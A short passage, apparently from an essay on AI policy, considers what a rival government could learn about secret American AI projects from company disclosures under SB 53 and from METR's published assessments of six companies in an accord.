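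A rival would have particular reason to fear a secret project for the American government, but such a project is also the least likely to appear in company disclosures. Under SB 53, companies may redact the documents they publish to protect national security. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

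A rival could still learn something from published assessments. METR would risk its reputation by publishing a false one, so a series of detailed reports is better evidence than a company's own claims. The rival could also notice if the reports suddenly stopped or began to note that important evidence was missing, but it couldn't tell whether the cause was a secret research programme or a dispute over trade secrets. American officials couldn't learn even this about Chinese laboratories, because all six companies in the accord are American.
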